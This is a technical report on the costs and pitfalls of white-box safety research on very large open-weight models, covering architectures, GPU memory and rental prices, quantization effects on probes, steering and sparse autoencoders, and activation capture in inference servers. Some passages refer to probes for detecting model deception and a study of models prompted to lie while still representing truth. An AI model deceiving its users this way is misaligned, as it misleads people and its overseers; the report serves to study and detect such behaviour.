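# The practical limits of white-box safety research on open models of 400 billion to a trillion parameters

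## The models, the methods and the question

White-box safety research reads or changes a model's internal computation, not only its inputs and outputs. A team might train a small classifier on the numbers a language model computes internally to detect when it is lying, or alter those numbers during a run to see whether its behaviour changes. This work requires the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of learned numbers that define it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their flagship models private, so outside researchers can only send those models text and study the replies.

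Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, offer a way around this. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) have since published models with between 671 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Most white-box research still uses far smaller open models, which leaves a difference in size, or scale gap, between the open models researchers usually study and the closed models whose safety is in question. Moving the research onto the very large open models might narrow that gap. Whether the move is worth making depends on how much memory, compute and storage white-box work needs on a model of 400 billion to a trillion parameters. It also depends on whether results from such a model are good evidence about closed frontier models, which other companies built with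 different data and methods.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A toy model might have two layers and represent each token as four numbers. Given the text "The door is locked", it first turns the token "locked" into a vector, say (1, 0, 2, −1). In layer 1, an attention component, which moves information between tokens, adds (0, 1, 0, 0), perhaps because "door" came earlier. Then a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, adds (0.5, 0, −1, 0), making the vector (1.5, 1, 1, −1). Layer 2 adds two more vectors in the same way, giving (1, 1, 2, 1). The model uses this final vector to score every token that could come next.

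A model's activations are the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. The activations that white-box researchers use most are those in the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer, with every layer adding its output. The length of this vector, four in the toy example, is called the hidden width.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how much activation data a model will produce. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a hidden width of 7,168, so saving the residual stream after every layer means storing 437,248 numbers per token. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters but produces almost five times as much, about 2.06 million numbers per token, because it has 126 layers and a width of 16,384.

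### Mixture of experts

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Nearly all the larger open models use a mixture of experts (MoE) instead. They replace the feed-forward network in a layer with many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

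Suppose each of the toy model's two layers has 50 attention parameters and four experts of 100 parameters each, and the router picks one expert per token. Ignoring the router's own few parameters, the model has 900 parameters but uses only 300 of them, the active parameters, for any one token. "Locked" might go to expert 3 in layer 1 and expert 1 in layer 2, while "door" takes a different path.

Real models are much sparser than this. Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI, sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 32.6 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would process about 2% of them. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how. The router turns the token's 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, adds a correction to each,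 and keeps the top 16. A projection shrinks the token to 3,584 numbers before the chosen experts process it, and the model weights their outputs by the routing scores. Two more experts process every token at full width.

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory its weights need, while its active parameter count is a rough guide to the computation per token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 104 billion are active for each token.

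### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as deception. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. With weights (0, 1, 0, 1), the toy's final vector (1, 1, 2, 1) scores 2, and a threshold of 1.5 would flag it. A probe doesn't change the model's computation, so an accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it.

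A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations during a run to push the model's behaviour one way. Adding three times (0, 1, 0, 0) to the toy's vector after layer 1 turns (1.5, 1, 1, −1) into (1.5, 4, 1, −1), and layer 2 then computes from the altered numbers. If the output changes as predicted, and an arbitrary vector of the same length doesn't change it in the same way, the direction has a causal effect.

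A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a latent. An SAE with sixteen latents might rebuild (1, 1, 2, 1) as 1 × (1, 1, 0, 1) plus 2 × (0, 0, 1, 0), with the other fourteen latents at zero. Researchers then work out what each latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. Unlike probes, SAEs don't need labelled examples of the property in question, but they need far more activations.

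### The large open models

The table below lists the most relevant models in order of release. Precision is the number format of the published weights. BF16 takes two bytes per parameter, FP8 takes one, and FP4, INT4 and MXFP4 take about half a byte. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization.

| Model | Released | Total / active parameters | Layers | Hidden width | Precision | Licence |
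|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405B / 405B (dense) | 126 | 16,384 | BF16 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B / 37B | 61 | 7,168 | FP8 | DeepSeek model licence |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 671B / 37B | 61 | 7,168 | FP8 | MIT |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1.04T / 32.6B | 61 | 7,168 | FP8 | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 1T / 32B | 61 | 7,168 | INT4 | Modified MIT |
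| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 1T / 32B | 61 | 7,168 | INT4 | Modified MIT |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B / 40B | 80 | 6,144 | BF16 | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 61 | 7,168 (× 4 streams) | FP4 experts | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | 93 | 7,168 | MXFP4 | Kimi K3 License |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | 744B / 40B | 80 | 6,144 | FP8 | Near-MIT |

Several rows are one model with different training on top. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, and K2 Thinking and K2.5 share the K2 architecture. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, GLM-5.3 belongs to the same 744-billion-parameter line as its predecessors and had a large additional round of training on agent tasks. These families are convenient for white-box work because a researcher can compare the same layer in V3 and R1 to see what the reasoning training changed,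 although a probe trained on one model may fail on the other.

Published sizes can also vary. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives V4-Pro 1.6 trillion parameters, but SemiAnalysis notes that the model card for the August version lists 1.7 trillion.

Developers of the newer releases use four-bit weights during training rather than making a lossy four-bit copy afterwards. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, training used four-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, and DeepSeek likewise trained V4's experts with FP4 in the loop. Users talk to the four-bit model, so it is the right one for researchers to study.

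The licences seldom restrict research. MIT terms permit almost anything, and according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the GLM-5.3 licence differs from them in one clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. Moonshot used a modified MIT licence for the K2 line but has its own licence for K3, which a group should read before it publishes altered weights.

Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs, lists three more releases of a trillion parameters or above from the two weeks around the start of November 2026: a 1-trillion model from Mistral, a 1.6-trillion model from Meituan, and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion. K2-Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and unrelated to Kimi K2, is just under the size range, with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its release includes 68 tagged checkpoints from successive stages of training,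 along with the pre-training data (*K2-Horizon*, 2026), which none of the models in the table offers. This makes it better suited than a larger model with only final weights to studying when in training a probe's signal first appears.

### Where the simple picture of the residual stream fails

DeepSeek-V3, R1, the K2 models and GLM-5 keep the plain residual stream of the toy example. Some of the newest models do not, which affects where a researcher should attach a probe or steering vector.

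DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four vectors of 7,168 numbers per token instead of one. At each layer, the model blends the four into a single 7,168-number input, runs the layer on it, and distributes the output back over the four. The two natural places to capture activations are therefore the blended input and the full state of 28,672 numbers. A probe for one will not fit the other. The blending weights also depend on the full state, so adding a steering vector to that state can change how the four vectors are blended as well as what they contain.

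*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3's "attention residuals" as letting layers draw on the residual streams of earlier layers, weighted by an attention score. A later layer may therefore take input from a state computed before the researcher's intervention, so steering at a middle layer could have a weaker effect than the same steering in DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5.4, which Raschka dates to 23 November 2026, runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so its 78 distinct layers make 106 steps and "the activations at layer 40" could refer to either pass.

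White-box work on the newest models is still possible, but code and rules of thumb from smaller models need checking first. That is a good reason to begin with V3 or K2, even though stronger models exist.

### Sibling models, and why researchers look beyond them

A sibling model is an open-weight model released by the developer of a closed flagship and built with related methods. The best-documented case is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. The *gpt-oss model card* gives it 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, in 36 layers. *Introducing gpt-oss* states that its post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, was similar to that of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and aimed at the same written specification of behaviour. If that kind of post-training produces a safety property, gpt-oss-120b is a sensible place to look for it.

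Google's Gemma models are related to its closed Gemini models in a similar way, but they are smaller still. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 at 25.2 billion parameters. None of the 75 models in that list comes from Anthropic.

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and is seven times the size of gpt-oss-120b. It shares a name with Muse Spark, Meta's closed flagship, but that is weak evidence that Meta trained the two models in the same way. Raschka's catalogue entry covers the open model's architecture and licence but not its training. If the two do share a training lineage, Muse Spark Open is by far the largest open sibling of a closed model and a strong candidate for the kind of work described here. Llama 3.1 405B is not such a sibling, because Meta released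 it as its own flagship when it had no closed one.

Before Muse Spark Open, a researcher who wanted a sibling had to accept a model of little more than 100 billion parameters, with about a seventh of the active parameters of DeepSeek-V3. That is the main reason to turn to larger models from other developers. The larger models are also closer to closed frontier models in capability. Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though the gap was wider on longer, multi-step attacks. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind closed frontier models in reasoning. Some behaviours of interest to safety researchers have also so far been found only in the larger open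 models.

DeepSeek and Z.ai did not train V4 and GLM-5 towards OpenAI's or Anthropic's specification of behaviour. DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models for V4 and distilled them into one, while Z.ai put GLM-5 through successive rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Researchers therefore face a trade-off, because gpt-oss-120b has the relevant training but is too small, while DeepSeek-V3 is closer to the right size but was trained differently. Whether size or training matters more probably depends on the property under study. Findings about how large models represent truth and falsehood may well carry over from one developer's models to another's, but findings about a habit that one company's training instilled are much less likely to.

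## Fitting the model into memory: precision, hardware and price

A researcher who chooses one of these models first needs GPUs with enough memory to hold it. All of the weights have to be in memory while the model runs, so memory usually determines how much hardware to rent.

### How much memory the weights take

A model needs memory equal to its parameter count times the bytes per parameter, plus room for the attention cache, the serving software's buffers and any activations the researcher captures. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take about 810 GB in BF16 and 405 GB in FP8. In FP8, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 take about 670 GB and those of Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 1,040 GB. The INT4 file for Kimi K2 Thinking is 594 GB, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models*. That is more than the roughly 520 GB expected at half a byte per parameter, probably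 because some weights stay in a higher precision.

The attention cache stores what the model needs to look back at earlier tokens, so it grows with the amount of text in memory. The Kempner Institute's deployment guide, *Llama 3.1 405B*, gives the cache's size as 123 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens, or a little under 1 MB per token. White-box experiments seldom need texts that long, and a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each would take about 16 GB.

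Captured activations can take more memory than the cache. For the same batch, one layer of Llama's residual stream in BF16 takes about 0.5 GB, and all 126 layers take 68 GB. All 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 would take 14 GB.

The table shows how much memory is left on three common eight-GPU nodes after the weights are loaded. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, an H200 has 141 GB according to NVIDIA, and the newer B200 has 192 GB according to Hostinger's rental page, *ऑन-डिमांड जीपीयू किराए पर लें*.

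| Model and format | Weights | 8 × H100 (640 GB) | 8 × H200 (1,128 GB) | 8 × B200 (1,536 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, BF16 | 810 GB | does not fit | 318 GB | 726 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 405 GB | 235 GB | 723 GB | 1,131 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1, FP8 | 671 GB | does not fit | 457 GB | 865 GB |
| GLM-5, BF16 | 1,488 GB | does not fit | does not fit | 48 GB |
| GLM-5.3, FP8 | 744 GB | does not fit | 384 GB | 792 GB |
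| Kimi K2, FP8 | 1,040 GB | does not fit | 88 GB | 496 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, INT4 | 594 GB | 46 GB | 534 GB | 942 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FP4 experts | at least 800 GB | does not fit | up to 328 GB | up to 736 GB |
| Kimi K3, MXFP4 | at least 1,400 GB | does not fit | does not fit | up to 136 GB |

Spare memory below about a tenth of the size of the weights is a warning sign. K2 Thinking fits on eight H100s, but this leaves under 6 GB free per GPU, which is little room for a batch of text and even less for captured activations. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes running K2 Thinking across eight GPUs but doesn't name the type. H200s, or GPUs with more memory, would be the comfortable choice.

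The documentation for common serving programs matches the arithmetic. vLLM (2024) runs the FP8 version of Llama 405B on eight H100s and splits the BF16 version over several nodes, and SGLang likewise needs one node for FP8 and two for 16-bit weights. The Kempner guide lists a minimum of 11 H100s for the BF16 weights, or 12 with a full-length context, but uses 16 to leave headroom. AMD's MI300X has 192 GB per GPU, so four can hold the FP8 version. dstack's *Exploring inference memory saturation effect*, a vendor's benchmark, includes a set-up with two copies of the model on four GPUs each.

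### Computation per token

Llama 405B needs less memory than DeepSeek-V3 at the same precision, but roughly eleven times as much arithmetic per token. Each weight used to process a token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, which comes to about 810 billion operations for Llama's 405 billion weights and about 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active ones. DeepSeek-V3 still needs all 671 billion weights in memory, because its router may send the next token to any of the experts.

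The difference in running time is smaller. In an August 2024 test on eight H200s, NVIDIA ran Llama 405B in FP8 on prompts of 2,048 tokens with 128 tokens of output and generated 463 output tokens per second, which works out to 3.6 texts, or about 7,400 prompt tokens, per second. Goodfire processed about 14,000 tokens per second with K2 Thinking on an eight-GPU node while also saving activations. That is about twice as fast, whereas active parameters alone would predict a gap of nearly thirteen times. The comparison is loose because the software and probably the hardware were different, and NVIDIA's run included generation. But MoE models do lose time moving tokens between GPUs that hold different experts, so it would be risky to budget for an elevenfold saving without measuring it.

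### What a day costs

GPU rental prices rose sharply in 2026, and published figures differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100 transactions in mid-October were priced at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

The spread for the B200 is much wider. *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), a Russian news report based on figures from the data firm Silicon Data, put the rental price at $5.50 to $5.80 in August. By 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" price of $9.52. The two sources may measure different things, but some of the gap is probably a real increase. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing B200 rents up 120% since January and H200 rents up 160%.

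H200 prices are the hardest to estimate. The cheapest on-demand offer in gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour* (2026) was $3.44 an hour, but that figure is from June and isn't a typical price. The calculations below assume $5 an hour, a guess between the H100 and B200 prices.

| Configuration | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 24 hours | What it holds comfortably |
|---|---|---|---|
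| 8 × H100 | $2.74–3.53 | $526–678 | Llama 405B in FP8 |
| 16 × H100 | $2.74–3.53 | $1,052–1,356 | Llama 405B in BF16, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K2 |
| 8 × H200 | about $5 (estimate) | about $960 | Llama 405B in BF16, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.3, K2 Thinking |
| 8 × B200 | $5.50–9.52 | $1,056–1,828 | The same, plus Kimi K2 in FP8 |

The large cloud companies charge much more. In September, an on-demand node of eight H100s cost $55.04 an hour on Amazon Web Services and $88.49 on Google Cloud, according to Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *Cloud GPU Rental Prices Comparison* (2026) gives $98.32 for Microsoft's Azure, or about $2,360 a day. It also lists a single H100 for $1.33 on a marketplace, but a single card doesn't help someone who needs eight in one machine. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed B200s from $3.06 in early September, including spot offers. The provider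 can take back a spot machine at short notice, and the researcher then has to load the model again.

Loading and idle time add to the bill. Downloading Kimi K2 takes 17 minutes at 1 GB per second and over an hour at a quarter of that speed. After a crash, the weights have to be loaded from disk to the GPUs again. Suppose a researcher rents eight H200s for a day at $5 per GPU-hour, spends one hour downloading, loses another to four restarts, and leaves the node idle for eight hours overnight. The $960 buys 14 working hours at about $69 each, compared with the nominal $40. Shutting the node down overnight lowers that to about $46, provided the weights are on a disk that persists after the rental ends. Debugging the code on a small model first, on one GPU, also saves money.

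Researchers who can afford a node can't always rent one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Researchers can avoid renting by using shared services that host large models for many users.

### What quantization does to the weights

Quantization is the cheapest way to reduce hardware costs. Converting Llama 405B from BF16 to FP8 lets it run on one H100 node instead of two, saving over $500 a day. The conversion also introduces rounding error in every weight.

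The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each group of weights by a scale and rounds the results to whole numbers. INT4's whole numbers go up to 7, so for the weights 0.7, −0.32 and 0.04 the scale is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. The stored values are 7, −3 and 0, and the model computes with 0.7, −0.3 and 0. INT8 has a much finer scale, which gives 0.7, −0.3197 and 0.0386. FP8 also uses eight bits but spaces its values unevenly. Better four-bit methods choose scales more carefully or protect the weights that matter most.

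Converting a model to FP8 barely changes its benchmark scores. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations that Kurtic and colleagues ran on the Llama 3.1 family, including the 405B model. FP8 caused no measurable loss, INT8 lowered scores by 1 to 3%, and INT4 weights often rivalled the eight-bit formats. *K2-Horizon* reports that its 375-billion-parameter model in FP8 stayed within 0.7 points of BF16 on every benchmark.

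These results concern outputs, and a model can keep its scores while its internal numbers shift. White-box work depends on the internal numbers.

### Probes and steering vectors

Quantization error should be judged against the noise that exists without quantization. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters at different batch sizes and in different 16-bit and 32-bit formats, without otherwise changing the weights. In BF16, changing only the batch size moved the activations by about 1%. On fixed prompts, probe accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

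When the model generated text, however, rounding differences made BF16 runs choose different tokens, and a quarter of the runs had diverged by the twentieth token. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of the probe's classifications changed, compared with at most 0.15% where it had not. A comparison of two precisions should therefore use the same fixed text for both.

Khatri also found that Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number FP16 can represent, which left most of the saved data unusable. BF16, also a 16-bit format, has a much wider range and is the safer choice.

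The evidence on quantized weights is reassuring for eight bits and more mixed for four. In *Quantized but Deceptive*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested four-bit and two-bit copies of models of up to 72 billion parameters. They probed each layer and concluded that the copies still represent which statements are true, even when a prompt telling them to lie makes them answer falsely. The copies' answers were sometimes less accurate, however. Llama 3.1 70B was almost as accurate on simple statements in four bits as in sixteen, but its accuracy on "either A or B" statements fell from 90% to 86%. One four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 92% to 74% on "both A and B" statements. A team that labels its probe data with the 16-bit model's own answers may therefore have wrong labels for the quantized copy.

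Lowering a model's precision seems to change weak signals most. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) scored how well a readout of a model's internals picked up safety-related content, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Converting to NF4, a common four-bit format, moved the score from 0.56 to 0.43 for a tuned model of 0.5 billion parameters, and from 0.58 to 0.67 for one of 135 million. The score for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B dropped from 0.965 to 0.961. So an accurate probe on a large model will probably stay accurate after conversion, while a marginal one could get better or worse.

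Steering vectors also change little under quantization. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted vectors separately from 16-bit, INT8 and NF4 versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. Steering for sentiment reduced mathematical ability by about the same amount under INT8 as in 16 bits, while the NF4 result was inconclusive. But quantizing to NF4 alone lowered Mistral-7B's score on the maths benchmark from 0.545 to 0.365. A team that compared a steered NF4 model with an unsteered 16-bit one would wrongly attribute that loss to steering.

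*Steering Under Compression* left open whether a steering vector from the full model works on the quantized one. *One Vector or Many* (2026) tested this with steering maps, which push different activations in different directions, and found that maps fitted at full precision still reduced toxicity under both INT8 and NF4. Under INT8 the average push changed by 2 to 3%, no more than it changed when the map was refitted at full precision. Under NF4 it changed two to four times as much as it did with refitting. The experiment could not rule out that reusing a map increases the toxicity left after ordinary steering by up to 14%.

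### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs are more sensitive to quantization, because they split activations into thousands of latents, many of which activate only weakly. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) ran one fixed SAE on the activations of a 16-bit model and its quantized copies, using identical text. It counted a latent as surviving if its activity in the copy correlated with its activity in the original at more than 0.9. The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

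| Weights | Pythia-70M: latents surviving | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: latents surviving | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Gemma predicted text better at seven bits than at its original precision, yet nearly a fifth of its latents had degraded, so a good perplexity score doesn't guarantee that the latents are intact. The four-bit rows look worse than a researcher should expect in practice, because Duan used plain round-to-nearest, which badly damaged the models themselves. Careful four-bit methods do much less harm. Latents with higher peak activations were more likely to survive. At six bits, 92% of the strongest quarter of Gemma's latents survived, but only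 5% of the weakest quarter did. Safety researchers often want rare and faint latents, so it makes sense to train an SAE on the same version of the model that they will study.

Coarser measures miss this sort of damage. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that four-bit and eight-bit weights hardly changed the share of inactive neurons in models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and they saw no drastic change overall. But what the active neurons compute can change even if the number of inactive ones stays the same.

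### Whether larger models tolerate it better

Every comparison of internals so far used models of at most 72 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are safer to quantize. In *K2-Horizon*, a common four-bit format lowered the benchmark scores of the smallest models, with 0.9 and 3.7 billion parameters, by 5 to 7 points, but did not lower the score of the 32-billion-parameter model.

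Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite when they damaged a specific mechanism, the attention heads that let a model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They switched off enough of these heads in each model to cut their contribution by the same amount, then measured how much of the loss the rest of the network made up. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered about a quarter. Larger models also recovered less when the heads were quantized to four bits.

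The two findings are compatible. Gupta and colleagues held the damage equal across sizes, whereas ordinary rounding may damage large models less. But their work weakens the argument that a white-box result which holds after quantization at 8 billion parameters will also hold at 400 billion. It doesn't show that the result will fail, because they tested only one task, on models no larger than 12 billion parameters.

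FP8 is a reasonable default for probes and steering on Llama 405B. The remaining risk is greatest for null results. For example, an independent researcher who failed to reproduce an Anthropic finding on Llama 405B in FP8 could not rule out quantization as the cause. Four-bit copies made after training need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Models that exist only in four bits

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking for four-bit (INT4) arithmetic while updating a full-precision copy of the weights. The *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card calls the resulting gains in speed and memory "lossless", but outsiders have only the INT4 weights, so they cannot check what the rounding changed inside the model.

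The model card, as a user quotes it in the Hugging Face thread *Python script to decompress tensors*, points to a tool that unpacks the INT4 weights into FP8 or BF16, but unpacking doesn't restore the original values. In the earlier example, it turns the stored −3 into −0.3, not the original −0.32. A BF16 copy of K2 Thinking would take about 2 TB and hold the same rounded values. Comparing K2 Thinking with the older Kimi K2 in FP8 wouldn't isolate the effect of precision either, because the two models also differ in training.

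People use the INT4 model, so the missing comparison matters only when a researcher wants to know whether the four-bit format caused something they found.

Of the main models, only Llama 405B and GLM-5 were released in BF16, so researchers can directly measure the effect of converting to FP8 only on those two. GLM-5.3 had further training, so it is not an FP8 copy of GLM-5.

### Testing for the effect

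The test takes little compute. It runs the same text, about 50,000 tokens, through the BF16 and FP8 versions and saves the residual stream at the layers of interest, which takes about 1.6 GB per layer for Llama 405B. It then measures how far each activation moved relative to its own length. If the toy model's vector (1, 1, 2, 1) became (1.02, 0.99, 1.97, 1.01) after quantization, it would have moved by about 1.5%.

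The difference between the FP8 and BF16 results means little until the researcher runs the BF16 model a second time with a different batch size. If the two BF16 runs differ by 1%, an FP8 run that differs from them by 1.5% shows that quantization has added little, while a difference of 10% shows that it has changed something.

The next step is to repeat the comparison with the tool the study will use. For a probe, the researcher trains it on BF16 activations, applies it to the BF16 and FP8 versions of the model, and counts the individual classifications that change. Khatri found that comparing overall accuracy understated the changes by a factor of two to nine, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. For an SAE, Duan's method of running one fixed SAE on both versions shows which latents to distrust. For steering, the researcher can apply the BF16 vector to the FP8 model and compare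 the result with that model's unsteered behaviour.

One node of eight H200s can run both versions of Llama 405B one after the other, so two hours of rental, at about $80, would cover the test. GLM-5 in BF16 needs two such nodes. A group that can't afford to test either model could use Llama 3.1 70B, which needs 140 GB in BF16, but given the findings of *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a clean result there may not hold for the 405B model.

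## Capturing and storing activations

Once the model is running, the researcher has to get activations out of it. On a model that fits on one GPU, this takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, the library that most open models use, lets a researcher attach a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen part of the model finishes computing. The hook can save or change the result. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a 16-line example that sets three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, after which the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie".

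Models of 400 billion parameters or more need an inference server such as vLLM or SGLang, which splits the model over many GPUs and processes many texts at once. These programs are fast because they reorder, split and pre-record the computation. A hook written for a small model isn't designed for these changes, so it will often run without an error but save the wrong numbers.

### Why a simple hook fails

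On a small model, the hook usually receives a block of numbers arranged by text, position and hidden width. Inference servers use continuous batching, which adds new requests to the batch as they arrive and lays all the tokens end to end. Three texts of four, two and three tokens become a table with nine rows and, on Kimi K2, 7,168 columns. The table has no markers showing where one text stops and the next begins. The usual PyTorch expression for the last token of every text, `h[:, -1]`, returns the table's last column, which is nine numbers, one from each token, instead of three vectors.

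Long texts cause a different error. Before generating new tokens, a server processes the prompt in a stage called prefill, with many tokens in parallel. To keep memory use steady, it splits long prompts into chunks. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token prompt takes three passes of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,808 tokens, and the hook runs three times. Code that counts positions from the start of each pass will label the 4,097th token as the first, and code meant to save only the last token's vector will save three, two of them from the middle of the text.

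Prefix caching keeps some tokens from reaching the hook. When two prompts open with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the server can reuse the attention cache from the first prompt for the second. The model then doesn't process the shared tokens again.

When a model is split over GPUs, hooks can save partial or duplicate vectors. In the toy model, the feed-forward network in layer 1 adds (0.5, 0, −1, 0) to the vector for "locked". Under tensor parallelism, two GPUs might share that network, with one computing (0.2, 0.1, −0.4, 0) and the other (0.3, −0.1, −0.6, 0). The server then adds these and gives both GPUs the sum. A hook that runs before the addition saves a partial vector that is meaningless on its own. A hook that runs after it saves the correct vector once per GPU, which makes eight copies on an eight-GPU node.

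vLLM can produce partial vectors even on one GPU. It keeps a layer's latest output and the running residual stream as separate tensors (arrays of numbers), so *VERS* (2026), which steers a 1.7-billion-parameter model inside vLLM, edits their sum. In the toy model after layer 1, a hook that saved only the latest output would store (0.5, 0, −1, 0) when the residual stream is (1.5, 1, 1, −1).

A model that needs several nodes may also use pipeline parallelism, which puts a different range of layers on each node. If layers 0 to 30 of Kimi K2 are on one node and layers 31 to 60 on another, comparing layers 20 and 40 requires joining records from both nodes.

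The remaining problem is that servers record one pass through the model as a CUDA graph and replay it without involving the CPU, using fixed array sizes and memory addresses (Blum, Silberstein and David, *OrigaMI*, 2026). A Python hook runs on the CPU, so the replay skips it. *PreFT* (2026), which adds trained edits to activations inside vLLM, explains that if developers ignore this, either the server fails to compile the model or the recording refers to memory that the program has since freed and returns stale numbers.

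Researchers can turn the graphs off and accept a slower server. On Llama 3.1 8B, Blum and colleagues found that steering a single layer raised the time between generated tokens by 154% in nnsight and 443% in TransformerLens, two research tools that launch every GPU operation from the CPU. Their own system, which builds the intervention into the graph, raised it by 1.2%. The slowdown is probably smaller on a trillion-parameter model, where each pass keeps the GPUs busy for longer, and it matters much less in prefill than in decode.

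### How Goodfire harvested Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire wanted the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, to train a sparse autoencoder. Its engineers modified SGLang instead of vLLM because they thought it would need smaller changes. They prepared all the text beforehand and ran only prefill, which is much faster per token than decode and let them do without CUDA graphs. They captured the residual stream just after the server had added the feed-forward network's output. The GPUs had already merged their partial results by then, so the engineers did not have to assemble each vector from eight pieces.

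The pipeline then has four steps:

1. When the layer finishes, the server copies its activations into a staging buffer in GPU memory. The copy is quick because the data stays on the GPU, and the buffer comes from memory that the program reserved in advance.
2. The server adds a small record to a queue in CPU memory. The record holds a reference to the staged copy, the details of which texts it contains, and a signal that marks when the copy is complete. The model carries on without waiting.
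3. A separate CPU thread, the sidecar, waits for the signal and copies the activations into pinned CPU memory, which the operating system cannot move and to which the GPU can therefore transfer data at high speed.
4. A writer thread splits the batch back into separate texts, works out each token's position in its text, labels the records, compresses them and writes them to disk.

For the 10,000-token prompt above, the writer adds 8,192 to every position in the third chunk, so the chunk's fifth token becomes token 8,197 of the prompt. The engineers also had to account for fields in SGLang's bookkeeping that mean different things in prefill and decode.

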